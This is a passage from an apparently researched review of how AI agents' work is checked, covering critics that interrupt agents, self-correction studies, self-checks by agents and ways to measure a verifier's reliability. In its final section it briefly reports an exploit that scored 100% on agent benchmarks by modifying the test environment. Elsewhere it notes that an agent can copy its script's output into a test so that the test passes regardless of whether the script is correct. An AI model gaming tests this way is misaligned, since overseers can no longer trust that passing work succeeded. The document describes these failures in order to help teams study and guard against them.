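Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measure this by running an agent on the same tasks with and without a critic, a model that watches the run and steps in when it expects failure. In their notation, *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails without the critic, *r* the share of those failures that become successes with it, and *d* the share of the agent's successes that become failures. (Here *p* is no longer pass reliability, and *d* is no longer the error detection rate.) The critic adds *pr* to the success rate and takes away (1 − *p*)*d*, so

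$$\text{change in success} = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If revising fixes 20% of failed tasks (*r*) and breaks 5% of successful ones (*d*), it helps only above a threshold failure rate of 20%. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks gains 8 percentage points from fixes and loses 3 to new errors, but one that fails 10% gains 2 and loses 4.5, so revising makes it worse.

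*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on accuracy under repeated revision. If each round fixes a share *r* of wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of right ones, accuracy approaches *r*/(*r* + *d*) wherever it started. In the example that limit is 80%, so repeated revision helps a model that starts at 60% and harms one that starts at 90%. The limit is equivalent to the threshold of a 20% failure rate. The predicted curves fitted five rounds of revision well across eight models and eight datasets. But the models were old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and they revised without outside feedback. The theory's assumption that *r* and *d* stay constant may therefore not hold for an agent that runs tests between rounds.

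### What happened when an accurate critic stepped in

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. It scored an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Here a positive example is a step from a run that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

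The critic intervened when its estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, up to three times per task. In the "rollback" version, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the "append" version, the action stood and the agent received a generic warning that it might fail. Vasudev and colleagues tested each version with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for a total of four variants.

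The experiments used three agents and three benchmarks: HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (assistant tasks that need tools and web access) and ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home).

| Benchmark and agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
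| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best variant of the critic cut MiniMax-M2.1's success from 64% to about 38%, and the best variant for GLM-4.7 left its success unchanged. The GAIA test had only 30 tasks, so its figures are rough, but no variant helped any agent there. The only gain that looked clear was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, where the agent failed nearly every task without the critic.

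Almost all the damage on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. When asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen-3-8B had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. After the critic interrupted, the agent ran a search, which triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

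Vasudev and colleagues recommend delaying the critic, but the results are mixed. Letting the critic act only after step 5 gave Qwen-3-8B 53% on HotPotQA, which was better than most settings but below the 57% it scored without the critic. On ALFWorld, where early help was useful, the late-only versions eliminated the gain. Changing the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem on HotPotQA either, where success ranged from 43% to 54% across six settings.

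### Whether the critic's accuracy was the problem

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how the agent reacts to the critic, and only secondarily on the critic's accuracy. Their evidence supports only part of that. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B could solve 58 on its own, but the critic intervened three or more times on 78, including at least 36 of those 58. A critic that interrupts this often has a high false-alarm rate in use, whatever its AUROC. Interrupting at random at the same rate gave 49% success, compared with 51% with the critic, so using its verdicts to time the interruptions added very little.

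AUROC can miss this because it measures how well the critic ranks all the steps in a test set, regardless of the threshold. If late steps in failing runs are easy to recognise, they can raise the score even if the critic judges the first step poorly. This may be what happened, though the study doesn't report AUROC by step. A team using a critic that interrupts work should measure its false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, on the steps where the critic will act.

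Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect critic, which intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail, would raise success on HotPotQA by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. With *d* at zero, the gain is just *pr*, which is small because the agents recovered from only about 11% to 18% of their failures. Better verdicts would therefore help mainly by preventing harm. For MiniMax-M2.1, a perfect critic would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of 4.

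Raising the maximum recovery rate requires a more useful correction. *RIPPLE* (2026) tests this with a coding agent by holding everything fixed up to a certain point and changing only the critique inserted there. Compared with no critique, one that named the specific fault and a way forward raised recovery by 23.1 percentage points. A generic critique of the same length raised it by 2.2 points, and one that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. The warnings in the append version of the Intervention Paradox study were generic, so its low recovery rates may not apply to a critic that can identify the specific fault.

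A more detailed warning isn't always safer, though. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the fixed warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unaided rate, while MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

They suggest letting the agent finish two attempts without intervention, then choosing between them. With a perfect verifier making the choice, this would add 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1, more than perfect intervention in each case. On the few tasks where one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the real critic picked the right attempt in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a similar problem in questions about video, where using a verifier to choose among answers sometimes made results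 significantly worse if a simple vote was already close to the best achievable.

Choosing between finished attempts also requires that they do no harm before the choice is made. An agent can write two merge scripts and compare them, but to compare their results it would need to run each on its own copy of the database, because it can't run both on the live one and keep the better result.

### Testing the correction in a pilot

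Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing a critic before deployment by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without it to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. They advise deploying it only if *p* is comfortably above the threshold. This test is sensible because it measures the success of the agent and critic together, but the evidence that the formula predicts anything is weaker than it appears.

If *p*, *r* and *d* all come from the same runs, *p* is above the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, which means success went up, so the formula can't get the direction of the change wrong. The formula is tested only when the rates come from one set of runs and the outcome from another. The study describes one such test, on ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B.

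In that 50-task pilot, *p* was about 89%, *r* about 12% and *d* about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the formula predicted a benefit. The full evaluation on 202 tasks showed one.

The formula overestimated the size of the gain. Unaided success was 10.7% in the pilot but 5.8% in the full evaluation, so *p* was about 94%. With that value and the pilot's *r* and *d*, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. The best variant gained 2.8 points, and rollback, which Vasudev and colleagues recommend for pilots, gained 2.1 at most. The observed gain is also uncertain. They say their evaluation could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more, and they describe the result as directional. The *p*-value of 0.014 belongs to the best of four variants. If it is uncorrected, the correction for multiple comparisons they describe would raise it to 0.056.

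The disruption rate is the least certain number, because only a success can be disrupted and a success rate of 10.7% on 50 tasks means about five successes per run. The published percentages would fit three runs with 16 successes in total, nine of which became failures, and 134 failures, 16 of which became successes. If so, the disruption rate was measured from only 16 cases, which makes its confidence interval very wide, and the decision to deploy was based on a net gain of seven successes in 150 attempts.

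Chance also inflates both *r* and *d*, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks each time it runs. The gain from always choosing the better of two attempts implies that a second run of Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA without the critic would solve about 11 tasks in 100 that the first missed, and miss about 11 that the first solved. In their breakdown of a run with the critic, Vasudev and colleagues count 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, some of which may be chance variation. This variation tends to cancel out in the overall change but not in *r* and *d* separately, which is a problem when applying those rates to tasks with a different failure rate. A pilot can check for this by also running the agent twice without the critic.

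Vasudev and colleagues say that the main value of the pilot is showing when not to intervene. They don't report running one before the HotPotQA or GAIA experiments, where it would have mattered. A 50-task pilot would very probably have caught MiniMax-M2.1's collapse on HotPotQA, because the model would have lost about 13 tasks. Qwen-3-8B's loss of 2.3 points in its best variant would have been about one task, too few to distinguish from chance.

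## Which tasks can be checked reliably, and how self-critique has performed

A pilot takes time and labelled cases, so it helps to know in advance which checks are likely to work. Some outputs are far easier to check than others. An agent can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, without knowing how to solve the puzzle. It has no such procedure for checking the year of a treaty that it named from memory. If it remembered the wrong year, it will probably recall the same year when it rereads its answer.

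### What makes a check promising

Checking a filled Sudoku grid is easier than filling it in. In the worst case, solving time for every known method grows exponentially with the puzzle's size, while checking time grows much more slowly. Lu and colleagues give this as a reason such puzzles suit verification. They contrast these puzzles with questions on social science or general knowledge, where the verifier needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

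When a model checks its answer to a question about an image, it can repeat its original mistake, as it can with recalled facts. To check which side of a scan shows an abnormality, the model has to interpret the scan again, and whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open vision models on medical images and found that on average they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers as correct. Hiding the wrong answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't help much, because it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

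Whether checking is easier also depends on the method. Mathematicians have known a shortcut for verifying a matrix product since the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, pick a vector *x* of random 0s and 1s, and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *C* is wrong, the results differ at least half of the time, and repeating the test a few times with new random vectors makes a missed error unlikely. A verifier that multiplies the matrices again doesn't benefit from this shortcut.

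A check is also promising if it gives the verifier information that the solver lacked. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a script to wait until a database was ready. The agent wrote its own code to split up the database's address, then tried the script on an address that included a port number. The script failed with an error that the database "db:5432" did not exist, which showed the agent that its code had mistaken the host and port for the database's name. Rereading the code might have revealed the fault, but running it left no doubt. Similarly, the treaty question becomes checkable if the verifier can open the treaty.

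A check can't compare an output with a requirement that nobody has stated. In the example of merging customer records, "duplicate" might mean records with the same email address or records with the same name and postal address. If the agent picks the wrong meaning, it can write a careful script that passes all of its own thorough tests and still merges records incorrectly. A Sudoku puzzle avoids this problem because its rules fully define a correct solution.

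Finally, the verifier's errors should differ from the solver's, which using tools doesn't guarantee. An agent might run its merge script on sample records and copy the results into a test as the expected values. The test would then pass even if the script merged the records incorrectly. Luo and colleagues used a strong model to demonstrate good checking to weaker ones, and told it not to test this way. The expected result must come from somewhere other than the code under test, such as a trusted tool, a separate implementation or a new input with a known answer.

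### The early dispute over self-critique

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) traces much of this optimism to the belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. It quotes earlier papers that called self-reflection an "emergent property" of language models and said that models could correct themselves without human feedback.

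Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct one first. They found that some reported gains from self-correction relied on an answer key. The researchers who reported those gains had used the key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which kept it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

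Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the key to see how much it mattered. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, which the model answered here without access to documents.

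| Model and questions | First answer correct | After revision, stopping when the key says correct | After two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

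Every gain disappeared without the answer key. Some of the losses are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA, so its 2-point drop on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell too far for chance to explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options are all somewhat plausible, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards a different option.

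The gain with the key on the same questions may not show much skill either. Each question has five options, so a model that picked at random from the remaining options after each wrong answer would fix half of its errors in two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

The wording of the request for a review also matters. Llama 2 started at 62.0% on GSM8K and fell to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round of review, depending on which of three review prompts it received. In another experiment, where a model had to write text that met certain constraints, self-correction with prompts from an earlier study raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. However, the request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original request, the first attempt's score rose to 81.8%,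 and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

Stechly and colleagues chose problems whose solutions a simple program can check perfectly. In Game of 24, the solver writes an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver assigns a colour to each point in a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

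GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to judge it. If GPT-4 found an error, the next prompt included its criticism and all previous attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program judged the solution and either reported the first error or had GPT-4 try again from the original prompt. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type in each version. The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

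| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program names first error | Program picks from 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's false passes | GPT-4's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

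Graph colourings are very easy to check, since a program only has to compare the colours at the two ends of every connection. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings as wrong. It passed the other 5 along with 25 wrong ones, so only 17% of the colourings it passed were correct, compared with 24% of all the colourings in the test. A pass from GPT-4 was therefore slight evidence that the colouring was wrong. Its criticisms often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

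In Game of 24, a pass from GPT-4 multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 7.6. But only 5% of first attempts were correct, so if a pass raised their odds by the same factor, less than 30% of the first attempts that GPT-4 passed would be correct.

Blocksworld was the only task where self-critique helped, though using a program as the checker helped much more. (The paper reports that 71.8% of GPT-4's verdicts on this task were right, but its false-pass and false-alarm counts imply 82.4%, so at least one of these figures is wrong.) Self-critique failed when the names in the problem were disguised, even though the logic stayed the same. This supports Stechly and colleagues' argument that a task's formal difficulty is a poor predictor of how well a language model will check it, because the model may be recalling familiar patterns instead of working through the steps.

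They also found that detailed criticism usually added little. When a reliable program picked out the correct answers, repeated guessing without feedback did about as well as guessing with feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. They recommend using language models to generate ideas and external programs to check them.

More recent work suggests that the main obstacle is still recognising an error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write out their reasoning as separate steps. When an answer key showed that the final answer was wrong, the model looked for the first faulty step and restarted from there, which produced gains of 20–40%. The researchers also found that existing self-correction methods can break more answers than they fix when there is no key. Their own method still gave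 a net improvement without one, so the early results don't mean that self-critique always fails.

### Self-checks compared with checks by other models

Huang and colleagues and Stechly and colleagues tested only a few models, all of them now old. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their results come from the 21 models that were trained further after learning to predict text. They used the other 16, called "base" models, mainly to measure the effect of that further training.

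The nine sets of problems were Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, GSM8K, competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), CommonSenseQA, GPQA, and two groups of subjects from the exam-style benchmark MMLU. A verifier received a problem with a "student's answer", reasoned about it, and declared the answer correct or incorrect, so it wasn't told when it was judging its own work.

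Verification helped most on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME. It helped less on matrix multiplication and on questions that depend on knowledge: CommonSenseQA, GPQA and both parts of MMLU. This fits the idea that checking works best where it is easier than solving, but the theory about running times can't explain much of the pattern because the puzzles were so small. The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT puzzles had at most eight variables, which gives at most 256 combinations to try. The more practical explanation is that a verifier can test a proposed answer against the rules one at a time.

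The relationship between the verifier and the model it checked mattered on every type of task. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked another model from its own family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. More capable models were generally more accurate verifiers, but they passed a larger share of the wrong answers when judging their own or their family's work. When verifiers checked models from other families, that share fell slightly as the verifier became more capable.

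Reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning, widened this difference. It raised the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and the Qwen3 models by 35.4%, and both groups became better at checking other families' answers. When they checked their own, they rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, and the verifier gain fell.

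Part of that fall occurs because the gain can't be larger than the solver's error rate. If accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, the largest possible gain drops from 50 points to 15. Lu and colleagues also suggest that models with reasoning training already check themselves while solving. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, a second check will usually find nothing. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the difference is large.

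### Errors that solver and verifier share

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were. They turned each solution into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and calculated the average similarity for each pair of models. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the solver's. Verifier gain also fell as similarity rose when the two models came from different families, but the gains within families were too small to show a strong pattern.

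The link with false passes remained when they used a second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text, adjusted for text that was predictable for every verifier. This adjustment makes it less likely that the result simply reflects weak solvers, whose errors might be both unusual and easy to spot.

Comparing self-checks with checks of other models can still mislead, because stronger models' errors tend to be harder for any verifier to detect. A high rate of false passes could therefore come from difficult errors rather than a bias towards the model's own reasoning. Jin and colleagues separated these explanations by giving every verifier the wrong answers from all six of their models, without saying which model had produced them. Their analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how hard each model's errors were to catch.

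All six models were still more likely to pass their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A verifier that passes 60% of such errors from other models would pass about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

These figures come from small models and medical images, so they might not apply to a large model checking code, but they suggest how to improve a check when no better verifier is available. Jin and colleagues had the model solve the question again, then turned any disagreement with the first answer into a narrow question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer. In a trial, this extra check withdrew 23.9% of the false passes and 12.1% of the correct ones. Those counts imply that the share of passes that were correct rose only from about 43% to 46%, which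 is far from enough to make a pass trustworthy. A later version of the method reduced false passes further.

Models' bias towards their own work may also be weaker when the requirements are precise. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models and found little or no tendency to resist corrections to their own drafts when a program could confirm that the corrections were right. According to the paper, earlier studies found self-preference most clearly when models scored the quality of free-form writing.

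Using a different model doesn't make the errors independent, either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

Song's own experiment used 30 documents and pieces of code, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews. The most important limitation for self-critique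 is that the errors were planted, so the experiment can't show whether the model overlooks its own mistakes.

### Evidence from newer models

Several 2026 studies measure how well leading models check work that isn't necessarily their own. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model, since one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27.3%. The smaller open models were more likely to accept flawed proofs.

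Difficulty within a task can matter just as much. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on citation checking and reports their recall, the share of target cases they correctly identified. Every version scored at least 93.0% on easy cases, but scores on hard cases ranged from 51.5% to 82.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 97.2% to 54.0%, so testing a citation checker only on easy cases can make it look far more reliable than it is. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered raised its score on hard cases from 64.0% to 82.0%, with almost no change in its false positive rate.

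Results on newer models that revise their own answers are harder to interpret. *BiVerify* (2026) reports that its self-correction method for mathematics, which combines forward and backward verification, raised GPT-5.4-Mini's score on the 2025 AIME by 63.3 percentage points with "thinking" mode off. It notes that models in thinking mode have less room to improve because they start with higher accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) similarly notes that asking a reasoning model to revise an answer tests only the value of an additional revision, after whatever deliberation the model has already done.

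### Agents that test their own work

Luo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about agents. They tested ten agents, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task. The agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. The study counted only checks that drew on outside evidence, such as running a program or inspecting a file, so its results don't cover pure self-critique.

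The reference labels came from replaying each run up to its first complete solution. Luo and colleagues had three language models read the log to identify the command that completed the solution, and record whether the agent then checked the solution and what the check revealed. A majority vote usually settled disagreements. Replaying the commands in a fresh copy of the environment produced a usable label in 98% of cases.

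The labels for the agents' checks are less certain than the labels for their solutions. On 20 logs reviewed by people, each of the three models' labels fully matched the reviewers' labels in 77–87% of cases for whether there was a solution, whether the agent checked it, and what the outcome was.

The table gives results for six of the agents and the average for all ten.

| Agent | First solutions correct | Errors detected | Passes that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
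|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| **Average of ten** | **31.9%** | **61.43%** | **51.52%** | **49.36%** | **57.3%** |

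On average, only 51.52% of the solutions the agents passed were correct, even though the agents passed 90.25% of their correct solutions. The main reason is that most first solutions were wrong. At the average rates, a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.34. For 51.52% of passed solutions to be correct, about 31% of first solutions would have to be correct, which is close to the measured 31.9%.

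If 80% of the first solutions had been correct and the other rates had stayed the same, about 90% of passes would have been right, as in the first worked example. Those rates would probably have changed, though, because the agents with better first solutions generally detected a smaller share of their errors. The six Qwen agents detected 67% of their errors on average, while the other four, which all had more accurate first solutions, detected 53%.

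A straight line fitted to the ten agents would put detection at about 35% for an agent whose first solutions are 80% correct. About 85% of the solutions it passed would then be correct, instead of 90%. This is a rough guess, since no agent in the study got more than half of its first solutions right. It agrees with Li's (2026) finding, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper. An agent could also reach 80% because the tasks are easier, in which case the remaining errors might be of a different kind.

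### The best case for self-checks

The agents' flags were much more reliable than their passes. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, so an agent that investigates its own flags will rarely waste effort on tasks like these. But if 80% of first solutions had been correct and the other rates had stayed the same, only about 61% of flags would have been right.

The agents' accuracy also rose by an average of 25.4 points after their first solutions, and every agent gained at least 14.6 points. The detection and repair rates account for roughly 18 or 19 points of the average gain. The rest must come from errors that the first round of checks missed and the agents fixed later, so the detection rate understates what an agent finds by the time it finishes. The study didn't test agents that kept working without checking, so it's unclear how much of the improvement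 came from the checks. Even so, these results are much better than those of the early self-critique experiments, probably because the agents were stronger and could see what happened when they ran their work.

Training can improve self-critique. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce solutions and a stronger one check and repair them, then trained the weaker model on these demonstrations. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training on complete solutions that the stronger model had written and checked itself raised the rate only to 55.1%. Checks seem to be most useful when they suit the mistakes a particular solver makes.

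Some of the scoring rules affect what these figures mean for a decision. The study takes the first solution that could be submitted, even if the agent regarded it as a draft, so it includes some errors that the agent never meant to leave in. It counts an error as detected if a check's output reveals it, even if the agent doesn't notice. It also counts a narrow check as a pass, so confirming that a file exists can count as much as testing everything the file should do. A team that wants to know when an agent can safely act should score the agent's own decision to proceed. The team may also find that thorough checks are far more reliable than the average.

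These command-line tasks have most of the features that make a check promising. The agents worked from written requirements and could run their work to get new information, but their passes were right only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the agent. Such features can help a team decide which checks to try first, but the team can learn whether a pass is reliable enough to act on only by measuring it on its own tasks with its own agent.

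## What counts as evidence that a check works

Measuring a check on the agent's own tasks gives good evidence of whether it works, but a team often has to rely on other evidence, such as an argument about how the check works, a published score or agreement from a second model. These kinds of evidence differ in which error rates they estimate and how they can mislead.

### Arguments from the check's construction

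Some checks don't need their accuracy measured, because their design rules out a wrong verdict. A program that checks a filled Sudoku grid against the rules and the original clues detects every error and passes every correct grid, provided it has no bugs. A proof checker's pass is just as dependable, but a rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, because a true statement can have a faulty proof. These properties hold regardless of which solver produced the answers or how often they are wrong.

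The guarantee covers only what someone has formalised. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a mathematics problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. The model answered only 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the stated condition, found that it held, and passed the answer. Substitution could not reveal the missing 0 because the verifier tested only the values the model proposed. A program that finds all the solutions and compares them with the answer does catch the omission. Similarly, a test that every merged pair of customer records is a true duplicate can't find the duplicates that the script left unmerged.

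An agent can also give a sound verifier the wrong problem to check. Yin built an agent in which a language model split each problem into parts and combined the results, while a program based on the algebra software SymPy checked the parts. The program gave the right verdict on all 42 of its own test cases. But the model sometimes split the problem wrongly, so the program checked answers to the wrong subproblems. In another failure, the model changed the answer while combining the parts, after the program had checked them.

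On 20 problems, the agent scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone scored 20 every time. The test was small, used one family of models and problems that Yin chose, and left no room for the checks to help because the model alone already had a perfect score. But the failures don't depend on the sample size. Formal proof has the same weak point. In Safe, a system that Yin surveys, the proof checker Lean verifies each step of a model's reasoning, but a language model writes the statements that Lean checks.

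A check's design is also no evidence that it works if the check doesn't run as designed. Yin tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source package for screening a model's inputs and outputs. When Yin switched on its fact-checking setting without enabling the check itself, no error message appeared, and contradictory statements passed in all 30 trials.

Agents can also interfere with a check. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three agent benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. Even when a check's design looks sound, it's worth testing the running check on a few outputs known to be wrong.

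### Labelled samples of the agent's own work

For most checks no such argument exists, so the team has to measure the check's accuracy. It runs the check on a random sample of outputs from the agent's ordinary work and gets a reference label for every output, whatever the verdict. If the agent revises its work after a check, the team also needs something like Luo and colleagues' replay method to label the version that the verifier judged. The team can then use this one sample to estimate the base error rate, the error detection rate, the correct-pass rate and the pass reliability, based on errors that this agent makes.

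The team doesn't always need all four. If the agent only has to decide whether to act on a pass, the team needs only the pass reliability and can label passes and ignore flags. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the team would sample from the 800 passes, of which 80 are wrong. The team can't tell from this sample whether using the check is better than having no check.

A team that labels only the outputs the verifier flags can't tell how often its passes are wrong. In the example, the team would find the 120 errors that the verifier detected and none of the 80 that it missed. Teams may be tempted to label only the flags because somebody usually looks at those anyway.

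The main gap in this kind of evidence is that it can miss rare disasters. If one output in 2,000 would wipe the customer table, a random sample of 300 has about an 86% chance of containing no such output. The sample may estimate the error rate well and still miss the errors that account for most of the average loss.

### Planted errors

When an agent makes few mistakes, or labels cost too much, the team can plant errors in outputs known to be correct and see how many the verifier flags. This estimates the error detection rate for errors of that kind. The team can also make harmless changes, such as swapping two independent steps, and estimate the correct-pass rate from how many of the changed outputs pass. Neither test measures the base error rate, so the team can't calculate the pass reliability from these tests alone.

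The result depends heavily on which errors the team plants. Zhang and colleagues tested the official checks for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On 33 of these tasks, the check rejected an attempt that did nothing, but caught on average only 53% of near misses, attempts that left out one step or got one detail slightly wrong. A team that tested the checks for those 33 tasks only with empty attempts would report perfect detection.

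Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, because a planted error is usually one local change that is inconsistent with the otherwise correct work around it. If somebody reverses a comparison in the merge script, for example, the comments and the other functions still describe the correct behaviour. But if the agent has misunderstood what "duplicate" means, the script, its comments and its tests will all be consistent with that misunderstanding.

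Natural errors have survived the agent's own efforts to avoid them, and a verifier that resembles the agent is likely to miss them too. People who plant errors tend to think of the ones they already know about, which are often the ones the check was built to catch. Zhang and colleagues warn that real attempts may be harder to judge than the ones they constructed. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors has the same limitation. Neither study compared planted errors with natural ones, so neither can show how much harder natural errors are to catch.

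Planting errors can also make a check look worse than it is, because an altered solution may still be correct. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of correct solutions to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but closer examination showed that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task. The tests' detection rate is 67% if all 44 count as false passes, but 90% if the 34 correct solutions are excluded. On a companion set of science tasks, the same correction raises the rate from 68% to 95%.

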